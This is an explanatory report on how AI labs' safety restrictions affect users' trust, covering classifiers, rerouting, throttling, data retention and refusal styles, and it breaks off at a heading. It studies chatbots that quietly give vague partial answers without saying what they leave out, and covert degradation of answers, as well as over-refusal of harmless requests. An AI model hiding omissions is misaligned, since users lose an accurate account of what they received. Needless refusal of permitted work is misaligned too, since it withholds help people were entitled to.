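# How safety restrictions damage users' trust in AI labs, and how that trust is repaired

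## What it means to trust an AI lab, and which restrictions put that trust at risk

AI labs such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train large language models, the systems behind chatbots like Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and sell access to them. A model that helps a nurse read a test result or a programmer fix a bug could also help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, so the labs limit what it will do and for whom. They decline some requests, pass others to weaker models, slow down certain accounts, store conversations for inspection and ask some users to prove who they are. Many people who run into these limits mean no harm. How they react depends a good deal on whether they trust the lab, and the experience can change that trust.

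### What trust is

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Research on trust in organisations, and much of the newer work on AI, builds on this definition. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the outcome. Chatbot users are in this position because they cannot inspect the filter that stopped their request, and they have to take the lab's word for who reads a stored conversation.

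Trust in this sense differs from cooperation, because people cooperate even with parties they distrust when they have no alternative. A subscriber who stays because no rival model does the job has not shown trust, so renewal figures are weak evidence of it. Trust also requires more than predictability. The paper gives the example of a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news, so his employees can predict his reaction but don't want to tell him about problems.

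Mayer and colleagues traced trust to three judgments about the other party, along with the truster's own general readiness to trust people.

Ability is competence in a particular domain. A lab may train an excellent coding model and still be bad at telling a medical student's question about toxins from a poisoner's. Benevolence is the belief that the other party wants to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. When a cheaper model answers a question that a user sent to an expensive one, whether she thinks the lab was protecting the public or saving money depends on how benevolent she believes it is.

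Integrity is the belief that the other party keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. A lab keeps to a principle when it promises to announce every model change and does so. But a user who thinks no company should decide what adults may ask will not credit a lab with integrity for enforcing its rules consistently.

The three can vary independently, and a lack of any one can undermine trust. The paper also proposed that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when a newcomer has only reputation to go on, and that benevolence matters more as the parties get to know each other. These were propositions, not findings, and they concerned pairs of people at work. Later researchers extended the scheme to companies. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of research on programmers' trust in coding tools, describes one such model,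 in which shoppers judge an online vendor's competence, benevolence and integrity before they decide to depend on it. Extending the scheme to AI labs also seems fair, since they are vendors too.

### The model and the company

A person can trust a chatbot's answers and distrust the firm that runs it, or the reverse. *Conditional Values* (2026), a study of public attitudes toward AI, treats trust in a system's competence and trust in technology companies as "not interchangeable". *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 survey of Americans that measured trust in AI companies separately from trust in the technology.

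An experiment that shows people a chatbot's answers and asks how far they would rely on them measures trust in the model. A customer who objects that a lab stored conversations it had promised to delete has lost trust in the company, but may think as highly of the model as before. Most experiments measure trust in the model, while most disputes over safety restrictions concern trust in the company. The experimental results may therefore not fully apply to these disputes, though they probably apply in part. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), which compares a university's own chatbot with ChatGPT, cites earlier work in which customers' trust in a company's service chatbot depended on their trust in the company.

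*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) examines what people said unprompted about generative AI in 230,576 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025. Crowd workers labelled a sample of the posts, and language models labelled the rest. About 31% of the posts expressed trust and 26% distrust. Nearly all the trusting posts touched on competence, but only about one in nine touched on integrity. Among the distrusting posts, unreliability was by far the most common complaint, but more than a quarter also alleged dishonesty, which the study defined as failing to follow ethical principles that users accept. People also cited the companies behind the models more often when explaining distrust than when explaining trust.

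People may take a lab's honesty for granted until they think it is missing. The counts are too rough to establish this, because both the human labellers and the models had trouble recognising integrity in a post. The data also end before the main disputes over restrictions in late 2025 and 2026.

### How a safety classifier decides

Many restrictions begin with a safety classifier, an automated system that flags requests or answers as risky. Anthropic released the model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the model's classifiers as smaller AI systems that monitor each interaction and intervene when the main model receives a potentially harmful request or produces a potentially harmful answer.

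To build a classifier, staff first write down what it should catch and what it should let through. They turn those rules into training examples, train the classifier on them and test it, including against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick it. Some labs run the check in two stages. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request and sends anything it flags to a second check.

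A classifier in effect estimates how risky a request looks, and the lab chooses the threshold above which it acts. The classifier can't detect intentions, and a question about a software flaw looks much the same whether the person asking wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. Lowering the threshold therefore catches more misuse but also stops more harmless requests.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 requests in a million are harmful. At a high threshold, the classifier catches 90 of them and also flags 0.5% of the harmless requests, which is about 5,000 false positives. If the lab lowers the threshold, the classifier catches 99 but flags 3% of the harmless requests, or about 30,000. The lower threshold therefore catches nine more harmful requests and flags about 25,000 more harmless ones. At either setting, at least 98 of every 100 flagged requests are harmless, because harmful ones are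 so rare. The lower threshold may still be right if one of those nine could have led to a mass killing, but a person whose homework question is blocked doesn't see that benefit.

For Fable 5, Anthropic openly set its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knew were probably benign, a band it called a "safety margin". The margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, because one that gets slightly past the classifier tends to unlock something inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

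Besides moving the threshold, a lab can build a better classifier, which can cut false positives without letting more misuse through. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related switches to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests after it rewrote the biology rules in detail and retrained the classifier, which still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research requests. A lab can also change what it forbids. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session with the next version of the model, in part because the company now allowed people to use it to find software vulnerabilities. The 60% figure combines better detection with a looser rule, so it does not show by itself how much more accurate the classifier became.

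### The restrictions

After a classifier flags something, the lab still has to decide what happens to the user. Data retention and identity checks can also apply to people no classifier has flagged.

| Restriction | What the user sees | What it protects against | What it costs a harmless user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A reply or notice that declines all or part of the request | Dangerous help reaching someone who would use it | The answer, plus time spent rephrasing |
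| Rerouting | An answer from a different model, with or without a notice | Misuse of abilities that only the stronger model has | A weaker answer, from a model the user did not choose |
| Covert degradation | An ordinary-looking answer and no notice | Misuse by people who would probe a visible barrier for gaps | A worse answer, with no cue to check it, complain or go elsewhere |
| Throttling | Delays, lower limits or a temporary loss of access | Repeated attempts at misuse from one account | Time, sometimes on unrelated work as well |
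| Data retention | Nothing in the conversation; a clause in the terms | Attacks that only show up across many requests | Confidentiality, and for some firms the ability to use the service at all |
| Identity or age checks | A request for documents, proof of employment or evidence of age | Strangers using dangerous abilities; minors reaching adult material | Personal data, paperwork and waiting, or exclusion |

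A lab can often choose among several restrictions for the same flagged request. At launch, when Fable 5's classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead and told the user. It argued that this was far better for the user than an outright refusal. A lab can also have a reason to degrade answers covertly. Anthropic first made Fable 5's safeguards on building frontier language models invisible. In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, it explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and conceded that it had made the wrong choice.

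Throttling can affect far more than the request that triggered it. OpenAI explains on a help page for its GPT-5.6 models that an automated check may delay a reply, and that the user can retry with a faster, less capable model. After a series of requests that look risky, the checks may apply temporarily to everything the account sends, including questions unrelated to biology or security. Developers who use the models through their own software can face a harsher restriction. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that the company may suspend their access past certain thresholds. If the developer's organisation has not given each end user a separate identifier, the suspension can affect all of them.

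With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic on its most capable models be stored for 30 days. It said it needed the records to spot new jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests, and find false positives, and it promised not to train new models on them. Users have no practical way to check a promise like that, so data retention depends more on the lab's integrity than a visible refusal does.

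Labs usually offer users something in return for an identity check. Under trusted access, a lab lifts some restrictions for people who prove who they are and what they do. Anthropic runs one such programme for defensive security work and another for the life sciences, and OpenAI has its own. Approval can be narrow. OpenAI ties it to a particular person or service, project and model, and approval for security work does not include zero data retention. Age checks offer adults less, because passing one at most restores access they already had.

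### Who runs into them

Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This average doesn't show which users were affected most. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*, a post on a security firm's blog, called the figure "nearly invisible" to a general office worker but added, "For anyone running security work, that 5% is the job." The figure counts all sessions in which the safeguards fired, rightly or wrongly, though a practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US mistook it for an error rate.

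Casual users rarely ask about exploits, so they ran into the Fable 5 restrictions mainly when they asked about biology. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, and its later changes aimed to avoid restricting people who wanted to understand a symptom or a lab result. Someone who uses a chatbot twice a week may well not mind a weaker answer, or not notice it.

*Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) separates trust in a system's competence from affective trust, an emotional bond that forms more slowly and depends on the depth of the relationship. Companion-like systems encourage this bond through long conversations and personal disclosures. For a user who has formed one with a particular model, rerouting replaces their conversation partner, and a nearly as capable substitute may be no comfort. This is an inference, since the study concerns how trust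 is structured and did not test reactions to restrictions, but it fits the idea that benevolence matters more as a relationship goes on.

Developers and researchers trigger the filters during ordinary work. The practitioner in SecurityBrief US reported that routine defensive terms, such as CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known software flaws), often sent a query to the weaker model. A developer's product may fail in front of customers when the lab returns an error partway through a reply. Many of these users run the same tasks repeatedly, so they are better placed than most to notice a change in quality. They may also start with more trust to lose. In the Reddit data that Pessianzadeh and colleagues analysed, trust outweighed distrust among software developers, academics and technology professionals, while distrust was more common among the general public.

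Firms with contracts judge a lab by the written terms. A bank or hospital may have promised its own clients that no outside company will keep their data, and a new retention rule puts that promise in doubt, however good the reason for the rule. Such firms also have bargaining power that a single subscriber lacks. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that after business customers pushed back against the 30-day retention rule, Anthropic worked with more than 100 of them on a system that keeps the monitoring records in the customer's own cloud storage.

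## Judging whether a restriction will be read as dishonest

Two users can meet the same restriction and draw different conclusions about the lab behind it. When a chatbot refuses to answer a nurse's question about a drug overdose, she may decide that the lab built a clumsy filter. Her colleague may think the lab fears lawsuits and calls its caution safety, and he will doubt its honesty. Trust researchers separate these two conclusions. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a study of chatbots that correct their own errors, uses Kim and colleagues' distinction between competence violations, which are inabilities or errors, and integrity violations, which are dishonesty or moral failures. The most effective repair after a competence violation is to show that one can find the problem and fix it. A better filter would therefore satisfy the nurse but do little to restore her colleague's trust.

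Users may think a restriction is dishonest even when the lab knows its motives were good. Their trust depends on how they interpret the restriction, so the lab needs to predict that interpretation before it chooses between an apology, an explanation and a denial.

### Why one dishonest act outweighs one mistake

In 1979 the psychologists Reeder and Brewer proposed that people hold assumptions about how a given kind of person could act. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* (Rusconi, Sacchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the proposal and its early tests. People assume that a very intelligent person can do something stupid but an unintelligent person can't do something brilliant, so a poor performance proves little about ability. The pattern is reversed for honesty. Participants in the early tests thought a very dishonest person might well try to act honestly for a reward,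 but they did not expect a very honest person to try to cheat for one. On these assumptions, honest conduct is weak evidence of honesty, while a single dishonest act is strong evidence against it. A year of labelling every model switch correctly is therefore only weak evidence that a lab is honest, because a dishonest lab might do the same while it served its interests.

Mende-Siedlecki, Baron and Todorov (2013), in *Diagnostic value underlies asymmetric updating of impressions*, offer a simpler explanation. People give more weight to behaviour they think is rare, and they think both very immoral and very skilful acts are rare. If that is right, the asymmetry depends on what users expect of labs in general. Someone who believes every lab secretly weakens its answers learns little about one lab from catching it doing so.

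Later tests suggest that the asymmetry holds mainly for serious acts. Rusconi and colleagues ran four studies on moderate traits and behaviour. In the first, 48 Italian students estimated how likely a person with a given trait was to act against it. They thought a fair person was more likely to behave unfairly than an unfair person was to behave fairly. A later study found the same pattern for concrete acts, such as leaving out some information. If people expect someone decent to omit things occasionally, a single omission isn't enough to show them that a person is dishonest.

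Jørgensen, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm*, did not find the expected asymmetry, in which cold acts count for more than warm ones, when they tested everyday behaviour. In their first study, 72 participants read about eight fictional neighbours, one act at a time, and adjusted a warmth rating after each. Cold acts moved the ratings about as much as warm ones (correlations of .36 and .37). When participants then predicted the neighbours' future behaviour, earlier warm acts influenced them more than cold ones, the opposite of what the theory predicts. This isn't a direct test of dishonesty, because coldness is a broader category, but one of the mildly cold acts was a false excuse about a late bus. A vaguely worded notice is probably comparable to that excuse, but secretly weakening a product that people pay for is probably more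 serious.

A serious integrity violation can also damage a lab's reputation for skill. In four experiments with 1,418 participants, *‘If Immoral Then Unable’* found that immoral acts lowered people's estimates of a person's ability more than incompetent acts lowered their estimates of that person's morality. The gap was wider for extreme acts. The experiments concerned individuals, so applying the results to companies requires a further inference, though a modest one if people judge vendors by the same qualities.

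### How far one act moves a user

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief given new evidence.

Suppose a user is 80% sure that a lab is honest. She thinks an honest lab that downgrades an answer would hide the fact 5% of the time, and a dishonest lab 50% of the time. She then discovers a hidden downgrade. Her confidence that the lab is honest becomes:

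(0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.04 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 29%

Suppose she is also 80% sure that the lab is competent. She thinks a competent lab would wrongly refuse a request like hers 30% of the time and an incompetent one 60% of the time. After one visible, mistaken refusal, her confidence in its competence becomes:

(0.80 × 0.30) ÷ (0.80 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 67%

She started equally sure of the lab's honesty and its competence. Her belief in its honesty fell further because a hidden downgrade is ten times as likely from a dishonest lab as from an honest one, while a mistaken refusal is only twice as likely from an incompetent lab as from a competent one. It would take between three and four mistaken refusals to lower her belief in its competence as much. It would take more if they came from the same faulty filter, because they would not be independent evidence.

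Her confidence recovers more slowly than it fell. Under the same assumptions, an honest lab announces a downgrade 95% of the time and a dishonest one 50%, so an honest lab is only 1.9 times as likely to announce one. Three announced downgrades would bring her confidence back to 73%, and she would need a fourth to pass 80%.

The result depends on how likely she thinks an honest lab would be to hide a downgrade. If she accepts that honest labs sometimes have to hide safeguards from attackers, and raises her estimate from 5% to 25%, discovering a hidden downgrade lowers her confidence only to 67%, the same level as after the mistaken refusal. Much of the argument over a hidden restriction is about this estimate. The result also depends on her initial trust. Even with the 5% estimate, a user who began 95% sure of the lab's honesty would still be 66% sure after the discovery.

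Real people are unlikely to follow the formula exactly. *Beliefs about bad people are volatile* reports that an asymmetric Bayesian model explains moral judgments, with people holding beliefs about bad characters less firmly than beliefs about good ones. That would make a bad impression easier to revise than the example implies. However, older work cited by Rusconi and colleagues found that a reputation for bad traits is easy to acquire and hard to lose.

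Five questions help estimate how much a real restriction would damage users' trust. Each is about something that users may think is much more likely to come from a dishonest lab than from an honest one.

### Did the lab hide it?

A hidden restriction may not damage users' trust in the lab until someone discovers it. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative design in chatbots, some participants noticed strange behaviour but didn't challenge it, because they weren't sure it was intentional or assumed that language models just work that way.

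*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested how people react when they learn that an AI agent has used manipulative tactics on them. An interface exposed the tactics to one group during the interaction, while the control group learned of them only in a debriefing afterwards. The first group rated the AI's good intentions at 3.51 on average, against 5.02 in the control group, a large difference (0.84 standard deviations). After the debriefing, trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from secrecy, because people would object to manipulation even if it were announced. It also measured trust in AI rather than trust in a company.

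The launch of Claude Fable 5 allows a closer comparison, because Anthropic introduced visible and hidden restrictions on the same day. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, called the visible filters on cybersecurity and biology frustrating, but within Anthropic's power and "intellectually consistent". He accused Anthropic of misleading its users with the hidden limits on AI research. This is one person's reaction, and secrecy may not explain all of the difference, because the hidden limits affected his own field.

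Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had published the limits in one paragraph of a 319-page document, but the user saw nothing about them in the conversation. A lab should therefore ask whether the person affected would know about a restriction at the time, without looking anything up. Publishing it elsewhere helps journalists and researchers and may show that the lab did not mean to deceive, but few users will have read it.

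### Did it break a promise?

Labs make some promises explicitly, such as in a contract for zero data retention, and others through the product's design. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of how Reddit users react to new models, paraphrases a complaint from someone who picked a model and found that the service ignored the choice. When a lab offers a model by name in a menu, it implies that this model will answer.

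There is less direct evidence on broken promises than on the other questions, and it comes from research on robots. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a paper on how robots should handle their own failures, cites research in which trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. Because the robot had made a promise, an ordinary failure also meant breaking its word.

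Promising less can also reduce trust in a lab, because people penalise those who admit to exceptions. *On Being Honest About Dishonesty* reports, from six studies with 3,545 participants, that people can judge someone who says lying is sometimes acceptable, and acts accordingly, more harshly than a hypocrite. A lab that says it will never switch a model without notice may well earn more trust at first than one that reserves the right to do so in emergencies, but it runs a larger risk of seeming dishonest later. A sensible middle course is to make narrow promises that the lab can keep without exception. Before imposing a restriction, the lab's staff should search its terms, launch posts and interviews for anything the restriction would contradict.

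### Does the lab also profit?

Many safety restrictions also serve the lab's business. For example, rerouting can save money, and a ban on helping competitors can protect market share. When the lab says it acts only for the public good but users think they see another reason, their doubts about its benevolence become doubts about its integrity.

Forehand and Grier tested this in 2003 with 160 students (reported in Coppock 2003, *Coming Clean*). The students read about unnamed baby food, software, athletic apparel and health insurance companies that supported good causes. In one scenario a software firm paid its staff for time spent teaching people to use computers. Some students read only that the firm hoped to relieve a social problem, while others also read that it hoped to expand the market for its products. The students then said why they thought the company had started the programme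 and rated the company on qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

When the commercial benefit was apparent, companies that kept quiet about it scored lower, and admitting it did not appear to hurt them. Forehand and Grier concluded that people objected more to being deceived about the benefit than to the benefit itself. But among students who had not noticed any self-interest, companies that disclosed a profit motive did worse than those that did not.

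A related finding later failed to replicate, which is a reason for caution. In a 2015 experiment with 46 people, de Vries and colleagues found that people were much less likely to suspect an oil company of greenwashing (exaggerating its concern for the environment) when it gave profit as its reason for a green investment. *Profit Motives, Environmental Motives, and Perceived Corporate Greenwashing Revisited* (Løhre, Høstaker and Hoprekstad, 2024) repeated the test in a preregistered study with 516 participants. In the conditions that matched the original, the stated motive made almost no difference to suspicion (−0.09 standard deviations, against 0.98 in 2015). Participants also liked a company less when it cited profit alone, but they liked it about as much when it cited both profit and the environment as when it cited the environment alone.

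These studies don't directly contradict Forehand and Grier, because the students in that study read about both a public and a commercial benefit. Together they suggest that a lab should state both its public and commercial reasons for a restriction when users can already see the commercial one, but should not expect much credit for admitting it. The commercial reason is easy to see when a lab restricts the building of rival AI models. The policy analyst Dean Ball, a critic of the Fable 5 limits, said they strengthened the argument that labs use safety to justify monopoly.

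### Does the lab exempt itself?

Goldman also reports a different objection to the same limits from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. Howard objected that Anthropic was allowing itself to use its best model for frontier AI research while hindering others who tried to do the same. This is a charge of hypocrisy, and psychologists have studied why hypocrisy offends people.

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand argued that hypocrites offend because condemning an act falsely signals that one doesn't do it. In their first online study, 619 participants read about characters in situations such as doping in a track team or cheating in a chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only when they knew nothing of the character's own conduct. In a second study, condemning an act improved a character's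 reputation more than directly denying having done it. In a third, about illegal music downloads, participants judged a downloader who condemned the practice more harshly than one who lied about doing it.

The fourth study, the most useful for a lab, tested reactions to "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes committed it. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*, participants thought them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. In a fifth study, participants did not forgive hypocrites who admitted to an unrelated but equally serious wrong, so the confession has to concern the act they condemned.

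When a lab warns that some kind of work is dangerous, listeners may assume that the lab avoids the work or does it under strict limits. If it does neither, the false-signalling theory predicts anger at the lab. The lab should be able to remove the false signal by saying in the same announcement that it does this work and under what controls, but not by being generally open about other risks.

This advice seems to conflict with the finding that people punish those who admit to flexible standards. The difference may be that the honest hypocrites still said the act was wrong, while the flexible speakers said it was sometimes fine. If so, a lab would do better to say "this is risky when we do it too" than "this is acceptable when we do it". This explanation is a guess, and users may still find the exemption unfair once they know about it.

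### Did users have notice or a choice?

People often resist a loss of freedom more strongly when someone visibly imposes it, a response psychologists call reactance. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) looked for reactance in 1,482 posts on X from the days after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights, consent or fair treatment, compared with 14.9% of other posts. There was no clear link between mentioning a loss of choice and using the language of grief and betrayal.

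The link came mainly from posts with the strongest wording. Of the 31 posts that used terms such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% included claims about rights. The rate was no higher than average among the 41 posts that described the loss of choice more mildly. These groups are small, and the whole collection came from only 381 accounts. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because people who already tend to speak of rights may also tend to write "forced".

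Giving users notice may not achieve much if they have no choice about the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the same protest from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after the first outcry, then retired it in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Posting peaked around that retirement. The two removals aren't directly comparable, because the protesters had organised by the time of the second, and the second was final.

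A lab that blocks help with biological weapons can't let users decide whether the block applies, but it can let them choose between a refusal and an answer from a weaker model, or apply for trusted access. Even when advance notice doesn't prevent protest, it gives people time to finish their work and removes grounds for accusing the lab of secrecy.

### Putting the answers together

The answers overlap, so a lab should not simply count them. For example, a lab might send long questions about pathogens to a cheaper model. It could label each reply with the name of the model that answered and mention in its notice that this model also costs less to run. Or it could leave out the label and let the menu keep showing the model the user picked. The second approach hides the switch, breaks an implied promise and conceals a saving, but all three faults come largely from the missing label. Counting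 them as three independent pieces of evidence would overstate the damage, just as counting each refusal from one faulty filter separately would. Because the faults share a cause, adding the label can remove most of the damage.

The user gets the same weaker answer in both versions. If the conduct of the lab matters, the two should produce different reactions.

### When the complaint is about the lost service

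A sceptic would expect users to condemn almost any restriction in moral terms if they lose enough by it. People who lose something they value get angry, and an accusation of dishonesty carries more force in public than a complaint about inconvenience. On this view, the dispute will end when the lab restores the service.

Users can misidentify what bothers them. Many GPT-4o users said that newer models had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models on 14 emotionally difficult conversations, five times each, and scored the 2,100 replies. The models differed in how they balanced caution and engagement, not in empathy. If users can experience caution as a lack of empathy, some may also experience it as bad faith.

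Wu's larger collection of 61,846 posts partly supports both sides. A language model sorted the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, recording up to two per post. Of the reasons recorded, 48.3% concerned the experience of using the model, such as its style or a sense of relationship, and 33.4% concerned rights or public values. Most posts with a reason had two, which fits the idea that moral claims often accompany a personal loss. But about a third of the posts that appealed to user rights gave no other reason. Even those posts don't refute the sceptic, because every post in the collection carried a hashtag calling for the model's return, and someone who simply misses the model can still argue from principle.

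The reactions of people who lost little are better evidence. Anthropic estimated that the hidden Fable 5 limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, yet Goldman reports objections from AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Lambert's response to the reversal also does not fit the sceptical view well. After Anthropic made the restriction visible, he praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully address the broken trust. However, he had a professional stake, and the stronger model still did not answer restricted requests, so he had not regained everything he lost. The integrity reading seems to explain these critics better, while the sceptical view probably explains a good part of the GPT-4o protest.

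A randomised experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give every participant the same weakened answer and vary only whether the lab announced the change, what motive it gave and whether it followed its own rule. Participants would then rate their satisfaction with the answer and the lab's honesty separately. If resentment over the lost service drives the moral language, honesty ratings should follow satisfaction and hardly differ between groups. If the lab's conduct matters, honesty ratings should be lower in the groups where it hid the change or broke its own rule, even among people equally unhappy with the answer.

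The researchers could also ask an unrelated question, such as whether participants believe the lab's promise not to train on stored conversations. Participants who think the lab is dishonest have reason to doubt that promise, while those who are only annoyed by a weaker answer have little.

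## Refusing a request without losing the user

A refusal is usually an open restriction. The user can see that the answer is missing and look for it elsewhere, so she has little reason to suspect a trick. She may still be annoyed, and labs have looked for gentler ways to decline. Some of these make the refusal harder to notice, which may please the user at the time but gives her grounds to doubt the lab's honesty if she finds out.

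### Five replies to the same question

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared five kinds of reply to potentially harmful requests. A direct refusal only declines, while an explained refusal also gives a reason. A redirection declines but offers information on a related, safer topic. Partial compliance gives general information and leaves out the usable detail, without any sign that it is a refusal. Full compliance answers the question.

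The researchers recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant sent two ready-made questions to each of four mock chatbots, which covered dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. For each question, participants were given a short role that explained why they were asking. For example, someone who asked how to make fire without matches might play a camper, or a criminal who might need to burn evidence.

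GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance. For some participants, the chatbots answered the innocent requests in full and refused the malicious ones, and for the others they did the reverse. Each participant saw each kind of refusal once and rated every reply on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. The table shows how many points each kind of refusal raised or lowered the ratings, compared with a full answer.

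| Reply | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Perceived transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Explained refusal | −2.68 | −2.19 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Redirection | −2.74 | −2.25 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −1.21 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Partial compliance worsened ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did on all of these scales, and also on helpfulness, ethical appropriateness and how disturbed people felt.

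Whether participants played someone innocent or malicious had little effect on their ratings on average. The role explained about 2% of the variation in helpfulness ratings and almost none in the others. But it did affect how much better partial compliance scored than a direct refusal. Based on the study's regression coefficients, the difference in satisfaction was an estimated 2.4 points when the role was innocent and 1.7 when it was malicious.

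The best predictor of every rating was how well participants thought the reply matched their expectations. But they judged the match just after reading the reply, and asking about it then is close to asking again whether they liked the reply, so this result is less informative than it sounds.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested single questions with prewritten replies, that they could not check whether people stayed in role, and that the results may not hold outside the United States. The participants also had no work of their own that a refusal could delay. The questions were mild, including "How do vaccines work?" and one about the benefits of a balanced diet, and general information can largely answer both. A chemist who needs an exact quantity would get much less from a general reply. The survey also had no question about trust. The closest items were perceived transparency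 and willingness to use the chatbot again.

### When users find out

The researchers designed the partial replies to be vague and not to mention any limit, and they call the effect "an illusion of compliance". Participants noticed that something was missing, since they rated these replies 1.34 points less compliant than full answers, compared with 4.18 points less for direct refusals. Yet they rated the partial replies slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason. The most likely explanation is that many participants thought the vague reply was the best the chatbot could do.

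The researchers did not tell participants what the replies had left out and then ask them to rate the chatbot again, so the study can't show whether the advantage would last once users found out. There is reason to doubt that it would. A vague answer looks like a lack of ability until the user learns that the lab trained the model to be vague, and then it looks like concealment. The user may also have relied on the answer by then. A cleaner who asks which household products are dangerous to mix, and gets a few general principles, might assume that nothing important is missing.

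The closest evidence on discovery comes from people who use chatbots for emotional support. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 such users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six users and ten professionals. One user, who had turned to a chatbot after a parent's death, distinguished hard refusals from soft ones, in which the chatbot steers the conversation elsewhere. Hard refusals had made her feel ashamed, but she had come to prefer them because "they're easy to identify." She thought soft refusals might feel gentler to a newcomer, but said that to a regular user they were "camouflage" and made it harder to work out what was going on.

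This is one person's view, and changing the subject differs somewhat from giving a vague answer. Still, she had seen the same tactic many times, while each participant in the experiment saw partial compliance once. Repetition makes discovery much more likely. Suppose a user has a 5% chance of recognising any one silent omission. The chance that she has recognised at least one is 64% after 20 omissions (1 − 0.95²⁰) and 92% after 50. In practice she would probably notice them sooner, because spotting one omission makes the next easier to spot.

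### Safe completions

A model that gives a partial answer can tell the user that it has left something out. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this, using a method it calls safe completions. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details when asked neutrally how to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused a blunter request for the same details. An innocent user could therefore get a refusal just by phrasing a question badly.

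Safe-completion training judges the reply instead. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a polite refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries out replies and learns from their scores, other models grade each reply for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

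*r* = *h* × *s*

In an example with invented scores, a complete but dangerous answer with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0 earns 0. A flat refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1, and a general answer that offers useful alternatives, with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1, earns 0.6. The model therefore learns to help as far as it safely can.

The formula does not guarantee that the model will admit to leaving something out. The helpfulness score can reward "transparent, well-reasoned refusals", but it can also reward directly meeting the request, and a smooth, vague answer might score well on the second criterion. In the example that Yuan and colleagues print, however, GPT-5 began by listing the details it would not provide, then pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data and offered a circuit template without numbers.

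Human reviewers compared replies from GPT-5 and o3 to prompts about illicit behaviour, drawn from 2,000 real ones. They found GPT-5's reply more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3's in 32%, with the rest tied, and judged 90% of GPT-5's replies safe against 85% of o3's. The two models differ in many ways, but the helpfulness result was almost the same (53% to 30%) for a pair of experimental models that differed only in their safety training. The reviewers saw both replies at once, so when one model answered in full, they could see what the other had left out. But they had not asked the questions themselves, so they lost nothing when a reply was incomplete.

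It is still unclear how much user satisfaction falls when a model admits that its answer is partial. The closest condition in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues was redirection, which lowered satisfaction by 2.74 points, almost twice as much as partial compliance did. But redirection moved to a related topic, while an openly partial answer would keep the general information and add a sentence about what is missing. It would probably lower satisfaction more than partial compliance but less than redirection. A lab could measure the effect by sending the same general answer with and without that sentence.

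### Who gets the blame

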